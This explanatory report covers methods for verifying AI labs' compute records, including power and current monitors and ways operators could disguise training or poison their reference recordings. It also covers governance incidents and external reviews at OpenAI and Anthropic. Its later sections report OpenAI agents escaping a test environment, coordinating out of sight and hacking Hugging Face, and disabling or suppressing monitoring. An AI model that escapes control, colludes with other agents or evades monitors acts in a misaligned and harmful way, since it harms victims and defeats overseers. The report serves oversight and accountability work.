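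Cankaya and colleagues produced a detailed design and a Python simulation, but no hardware. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers at full capacity would send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They note that others have built network equipment with similar functions that runs at 100 gigabits per second. They expect a small demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

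They also estimated how much checking and storage the scheme would need. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. In the worst case, the company would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, and better data formats could greatly reduce the storage needed.

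The main weakness of replay checks is that models do not always give exactly the same output for the same input, so the checks have to tolerate small differences, which could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent this, and they report that it is already possible when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are all fixed.

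### Measuring computation by its power draw

Electricity use is an attractive measure of computation because every operation uses energy and an inspector can own the meter. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much an inspector can learn from a power reading about the total computation on an NVIDIA A100. They counted all hardware operations, including repeated ones, because repeated work also draws power.

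Operations use different amounts of energy, depending on the number format, the values of the data, how far the data travels and the chip's voltage. In the measurements, the most energy-intensive operation used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two. The same energy reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

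The researchers calculated the most hidden computation that a verifier could not rule out from the power reading, as a share of what the machine could do at its peak rate. If the verifier knows only the reading, the declared work and its number format, the limit is 1.16. This can exceed 1, the machine's entire declared capacity, because hidden work might use a faster format. The figure assumes that every unknown quantity takes the value that lets the most work be hidden, a combination that may be impossible in practice. In a test of a real case, a dishonest run hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

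More information lowers the limit. The table applies the paper's fractions to the invented site, whose chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at their peak rate. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole facility, so the last column is only a rough illustration. The conditions in each row also apply to the rows below it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity | Equivalent at the invented site |
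|---|---|---|
| The declared work and its number format | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| How much energy the declared work uses, from re-running it | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two tested AI workloads | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The chip was never cold or idle | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The site example assumes a 5 per cent error, which is only 2 per cent of peak capacity, so even the last row is less precise than the example. If all these conditions were met, a power meter could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁵. Every row from the second down also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for establishing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the declared work leaves the limit at about 1.

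These numbers come from one chip model, and the researchers used its built-in energy counter instead of an outside meter. A reading from a meter on the supply cable would also include energy used for cooling and power-conversion losses, which would add uncertainty. Still, the result is a serious problem for any proposal that relies on electricity bills alone.

### Recognising training by its rhythm

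Power readings may be more useful for identifying the kind of work a cluster is doing than for measuring how much. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

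Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a sonar method that follows a tone as its pitch drifts. On simulated five-minute power recordings, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The meter only has to take two readings a second, so ordinary equipment at the edge of the facility could be enough.

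They then simulated eight ways in which an operator might disguise the rhythm, and only one defeated the method. In its strongest form, this disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training tests, disguising the rhythm also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same loss. With that increase, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would grow to between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This exceeds the measurement error at the invented site, so an operator who evades the rhythm test becomes easier to catch with reconciliation.

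All the power readings were simulated, so the detection rates still need to be confirmed at a real data centre. Because the method detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself, other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger it. It doesn't cover training that avoids synchronised steps. Data centres may also install batteries to help the electricity grid by smoothing their demand, and a large enough battery would erase the repeating pattern in power use.

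### The experiment on supply current

The most complete test on real hardware appeared in November 2026. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took about 200,000 readings a second. The 62 runs, recorded over 23.4 hours, covered idle time, inference, ordinary training, work unrelated to AI and five general ways of disguising training. Every AI job used a model with 168 million parameters.

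Earlier researchers had trained software to distinguish training from other work. According to Kimpson, two such systems from 2026 were right in 97 and 98 per cent of cases, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent when work was disguised in a way their examples did not include. Kimpson instead trained software only on the declared work, which here meant idling, reading prompts and generating replies, and had it flag anything else. A separate set of recordings of honest work determined how unusual the current had to be before the software flagged it.

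With complete reference recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained disguised training. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of windows in which the model was generating replies and 0.1 per cent of idle windows. When run continuously, it raised an alarm only if it flagged three of five successive windows. Run this way, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes.

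The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle time and less than half an hour was inference. It raised none during inference, but that test was too short to rule out a true rate of about six an hour. The detection rates for most of the disguises come from recordings Kimpson made during development, while the false-alarm rates and the 188 episodes come from a later test day.

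The results depend heavily on honest reference recordings. When the reference contained only reply generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of declared idle time. An inspector would notice that failure immediately, but would find it harder to notice a different mistake, in which Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that taught the software but included it in those that set the alarm level. Idle time then looked so unusual that it raised the alarm level, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on declared work.

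Recordings made dishonestly can have the same effect. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level reduced detection of the hardest case to zero. Adding training to the other part of the reference could also prevent detection. In either case, an inspector who took the absence of an alarm as a sign of compliance would have no warning.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days, because with a short recording from one session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 per cent of reply generation on other days. The verifier should also occasionally run known training jobs to test whether the monitor reacts. Those jobs have to closely resemble the hidden work, because in one of the failures the monitor still caught ordinary training almost every time but missed all the disguised training.

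An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. The method therefore needs a full list of the company's workloads, with times, and a new reference whenever the company adds a new kind of job. This may be manageable for a cluster that serves one model but would be difficult for a research cluster where engineers try something new every day.

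### Signed reports from the chips

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. A trustworthy chip could sign a count of its own operations with a secret key, so that an outsider could tell which chip produced the count and whether anybody had changed it. A statement signed by a device in this way is called an attestation.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that observes the instructions and data going in and out. Tampering with the enclosure erases a secret key. The processors on many chips can combine their counts into one statement, for example that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. The company would still need its own record to show which data, abandoned runs and earlier models belonged in that total.

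The paper expresses confidence that some version is technically feasible, but warns that early versions may be less secure. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but did not predict that anyone would do so. Two years later, in their paper on power draw, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's activity counters did not yet exist.

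Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Their main worry is security. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer as well as the chip's owner, and existing chips that aren't secure enough may need replacing. Sensors and network devices are less precise, but some could work with chips already in use.

### Sites that nobody declared

An inspector can measure one site accurately and still not know that another exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company can see a load of that size, but it can't tell from the power draw that the site is an AI data centre, because many other facilities use as much. The traffic between the chips doesn't help outsiders identify the site either, because it stays inside the building.

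At the speed and utilisation assumed for the invented site, 10,000 chips would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, about three times the European threshold. They could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months.

*How to Catch a GPU* suggests using power data alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes tracking chips from the factory instead, because many small sites can work together on one run. An auditor can apply the same idea to a single company. If suppliers delivered 110,000 chips and the auditor finds 100,000, the company has to account for the other 10,000.

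An auditor of a private company also has evidence that would be hard to get from a foreign government, including leases, bank payments, insurance policies and contracts with cloud providers. Keeping a site out of all these records would require many people to cooperate.

### Protecting trade secrets

Some of these checks could expose confidential information as well as compute figures. Re-running a segment requires the model and its data. Sensors can also reveal too much, and Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers worked out a model's design from the magnetic signals around a chip. A slow meter at the edge of the facility is therefore safer for the company than a fast probe on every chip, but it gives the inspector less evidence.

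Hashes protect most material because they reveal nothing until the company produces the original, but a verifier could identify a very short output by hashing every likely phrase until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest grouping at least ten tokens of output together to prevent this. Their scheme poses a larger privacy problem for customers, because the company has to keep prompts and replies that it might otherwise delete.

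Inspectors who examine the evidence in private can make their conclusion easier to trust by publishing the method, the number of segments they tested, the size of the remainder and the smallest hidden run they could rule out. These figures don't reveal how the model works.

### From one chip to a data centre

The invented site has 100,000 times as many chips as either hardware experiment, and the pre-training run described in earlier sections used a model with about 2,400 times as many active parameters as the one in the current experiment. This difference in scale matters most for false alarms. One alarm in 8.8 hours is easy to investigate on a single chip, but with a probe on each of 100,000 chips, the same rate would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips or monitor a random sample, and Kimpson tested neither approach.

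Real data centres also run many jobs at once, replace failed chips and update their software. A method that works on one clean signal may do worse on a mixture. But a large hidden run would involve thousands of chips for weeks, which would give an inspector far more chances to notice it than a short run on one chip would.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the vast majority of the verification approaches it covers need years of research before anyone can use them. Baker and colleagues think determined opponents could probably get around the checks on and near the chips for now. They think interviews and whistleblower programmes, which rely on people instead of new devices, could provide some assurance sooner.

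Both judgements assume an opponent with the resources of a state. A company under domestic law is a weaker opponent because it faces fines, depends on outside suppliers and employs people who may report a crime. A check that is too weak for an arms control treaty could still deter a manager from leaving a run out of the record. Nobody appears to have tested the methods against this more ordinary dishonesty, but a company could do so by having one team hide a job and asking auditors to find it.

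### Records to save now

Methods for checking compute records from outside may improve faster than companies' ability to reconstruct old runs. A company that wants to prove in 2028 what it did in 2026 therefore has to save more than the totals in its compute record.

| Material to save | Later use |
|---|---|
| Serial number and location of each chip, with dates of arrival and removal | Confirming which chips existed |
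| Cloud reservation numbers and chip-hours for each job | Matching entries to the provider's logs |
| Number format and recomputation settings | Converting model FLOP to hardware FLOP |
| Regular checkpoints, with hashes lodged outside the company | Re-running a segment |
| Training data, the order in which the model saw it, and random seeds | Re-running a segment |
| Software versions, grouping of requests and division of work among chips | Getting the same result when repeating a job |
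| Power readings at least twice a second | Looking for the rhythm of training |
| A timed list of workloads, including idle periods | Comparing sensor readings with declared work |

Random seeds are the starting values a program uses to make its random choices. Without the same seeds, a repeat of the job will soon diverge from the original.

Checkpoints take up the most space. The pre-training run from earlier sections used 6 × 10²⁵ model FLOP, or 6,000 segments of 10²² FLOP, each lasting a little over eight minutes. If the model has 4 × 10¹¹ total parameters and each takes 16 bytes, including the data needed to resume training, a checkpoint occupies about 6.4 terabytes. Keeping all 6,000 would take 38 petabytes, or about €0.7 million of hard drives at the price Cankaya and colleagues used. The run cost about $84 million in chip time at $2 per chip-hour. To spend less on storage, a company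 could save every tenth checkpoint, but the inspector would then have to re-run ten times as much work to test a segment.

The hashes would take up almost no space, but they are the one item that a company cannot replace later. A hash that an outsider received during the run shows that the checkpoint existed then, while one made two years later shows only what the file contained on the day it was hashed.

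## Incidents and reviews that tested internal records and reporting

A few incidents and outside reviews have tested frontier companies' records and reporting lines. Useful questions about each are what the company's records showed, who learned of the problem and when, whether the board acted, and what outsiders could confirm.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Days later Fortune, citing about six people familiar with the team, reported that its compute had never come close to the promised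 share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute this. Figures alone might not settle it, because the promise did not specify which work counted or how much compute was due in each year of the four-year period, which ends in July 2027. If a company had secured 1 billion chip-hours for four years, a 20% share would be 200 million chip-hours, or about 5,700 chips running around the clock. At an even pace, the team would receive about 42 million chip-hours in its first ten months. If it used only 10 million, its members could say that the company had broken its promise, and the company could answer that the rest would come later.

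A record of each compute job's purpose would have let someone total the team's use each month. The promise also needed a quarterly amount, a list of qualifying work, and someone outside research management to report any shortfall to the directors. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's board received such reports. Outsiders had only accounts from people close to the team, most of them anonymous, and staff who lose a dispute over chips may describe it unfavourably. These accounts are good evidence that the team got much less compute than it expected, but weaker evidence of the actual percentage.

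### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

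In an earlier case described in Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's directors that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three disputed enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Her account calls for some caution because she was a party to the dispute, but someone with access to the files could check whether an approval was missing.

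The directors explained little in public, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a brief accusation. Regular reports from a risk officer might have given the board something more convincing to show them. But good records might not have changed the employees' minds, because they also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

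In December 2023, after Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check that conclusion against the documents.

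### Intrusions that OpenAI noticed late

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company discovered on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

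METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the attack and published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Enough evidence survived for outsiders to reconstruct much of what happened, but OpenAI did not recognise that evidence in time.

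A compute record probably would not have revealed the attack. The chips were running an approved evaluation, so an entry giving its purpose and FLOP could have been accurate while the agents did something nobody had approved. A risk officer could have helped more by setting a limit on how long an incident could go unreported. The invented company's quarterly report flagged any incident that took more than 72 hours to reach the officer, and this one took at least a week to identify.

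METR and Redwood also took part in a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. For compute records, this means that agents that launch jobs should not be able to turn off or edit the logs of those jobs.

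Another incident took longer to discover. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September. Discovery therefore took between one and three months, and the report followed between one day and two months later. Such dates will matter more when New York's 72-hour reporting rule takes effect in January, so a company's incident log should record when the event happened, when an employee first noticed it and when the risk officer learned of it.

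OpenAI does not appear to have said when its Safety and Security Committee learned of either incident, or whether the committee used its power to halt a release. The company slowed some of its reinforcement learning to improve safety, but outsiders can't tell whether the directors had any part in that decision.

### California's allegations

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His central allegation is that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the 31-page complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public. No court has ruled on these allegations.

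IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed attacks. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

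Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, so their full extent is unknown. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with the office and will keep sharing information. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI answered only some of the questions. Pusateri also says the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He says the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

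The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits gained through them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, although it could count violations differently. The evidence may matter more than the money, because if the case goes forward, the state can demand original logs and question employees under oath. A voluntary review doesn't guarantee either.

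The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how carefully it looked, since a company with better monitoring will find more incidents. These cases also became public mostly because something went wrong, while a risk officer who quietly stopped a dangerous test would not make the news. Single cases therefore can't establish how often internal reporting fails, or whether a risk officer would have identified the Hugging Face attack on July 14 instead of July 20. They do show that a company can have detailed evidence of an attack and still learn of it after the victim does, and that a board with full legal authority can lose a dispute with its own chief executive.

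### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has let METR examine its Risk Reports, sometimes along with the underlying material. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey about how employees used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk, and noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

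According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal security blog ai.rud.is, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The discovery led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks for the worse. The admission is credible because the company had little reason to invent it. If a risk officer's staff had sent the classifier a few test requests each month, they might have found the gap within weeks.

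METR's reviews of the August report differed greatly in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the report's reasoning but not the records behind it. They called their review "relatively lightweight".

METR's review of research speed was much more extensive, taking the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between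 March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Outsiders rarely publish conclusions based on a frontier company's internal compute data. Anthropic's compute may still have been growing. If, for example, it grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, it would still contribute to progress but could not explain why progress became faster.

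Readers can't check that conclusion without the figures, and METR had to rely largely on data that Anthropic supplied. The public accounts of METR's work mention internal data and interviews, but no comparison with cloud providers' logs or bills. Such a review can find mistakes in how a company interprets its figures, but is much less likely to find a training run missing from them.

Access to the private report showed that its wording differed from the public version's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged that this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor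 of 1.97. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

The omission mattered because a doubling of the pace of progress was part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis. There appears to be no public account of whether the directors discussed METR's findings before the announcement.

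### What reviewers may publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, who was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer before Jared Kaplan, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to reproduce it. This is a serious argument, since the report was about the danger of rapid progress, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its lead.

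Redactions haven't always been so extensive. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Such a statement is useful because readers then know whether the published findings depend on evidence they can't see.

The right to make that statement depends on the contract. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees the access it had promised to embedded evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms, which are more generous than those of the earlier reviews.

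| Review | What reviewers could see | What the company could block | Disclosure of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documentation and some technical staff, under escort | Sensitive details; the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary | Not allowed |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Any part of the review, or all of it | The review states that Anthropic made no redactions |
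| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and interviews with staff | Any non-public information | Allowed, including whether findings depended on redacted material |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Narrowly defined details, but not findings on risks, incidents or practices | Allowed; METR can also publicly question a redaction |

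The embedded team still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. If architecture includes the number of parameters, METR can't use the model's size to check a compute total based on chip-hours. Even if METR can check a total, it may not be able to publish the total, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute as an example of commercially sensitive information.

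Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and gives evaluators access like an employee's.

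OpenAI's chief executive has promised outside evaluators access similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI does not appear to have published equivalent terms, so its summer pilot is the best available guide to how it treats reviewers. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about limits on access. Private interviews matter because an engineer may not mention a run missing from the records while a manager is listening.

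Companies have reason to be cautious about giving outside evaluators copies of their records. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but every outside team that holds a company's records is another target for thieves. Letting evaluators work on company computers reduces that risk but also lets the company monitor what they examine.

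### Who pays the evaluator and who sets the standard

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In September both companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

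On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture meets the condition on ownership, and nothing public suggests that its fee depends on its conclusions. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to large companies and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it.

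The fee is a smaller concern. Even $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the firm would not depend on Anthropic to survive. But a harsh report on Claude could upset the people at Accenture who sell it. The firm could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators and their pay separate from its sales teams, and by letting the evaluators report to Anthropic's board committee.

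Accenture is one of the evaluators Anthropic can draw on, and it adds staff and experience of how large organisations use AI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, its work includes adversarial testing, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. None of these tasks requires a check of the compute record, although Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators can verify whether it keeps its safety commitments. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, therefore had less freedom to publish than METR, which Anthropic does not pay.

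METR is not fully independent either. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but accepts free access and tokens from AI companies. In August METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not depend on any single company's tokens. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic also decides whether to invite METR back, which creates the kind of pressure a METR employee described to California's senators.

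No outside body has yet set the standard that evaluators and auditors should apply. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The White House Accord requires an outside auditor, but Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore claim to meet the same commitment after assessments of very different quality. She also warns that a firm should not judge controls it helped to design.

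Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as Fortune discloses beside her article. Rules that favoured accredited assessors would probably bring her firm more work. Whatever her motives, anyone can check her point about the missing definitions against the accord's text. Her case for accreditation is weaker evidence. An accredited firm may test access controls well but fail to recognise a misleading capability test, and the reverse may be true of an unaccredited technical non-profit.

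Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the problem starts before anyone chooses an auditor, because AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Her objection applies fully to a statement that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe. It applies less to a claim that a particular run used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP between 1 March and 4 April, since an auditor with access to the bills, the scheduler's logs and the saved checkpoints could show that claim to be wrong.
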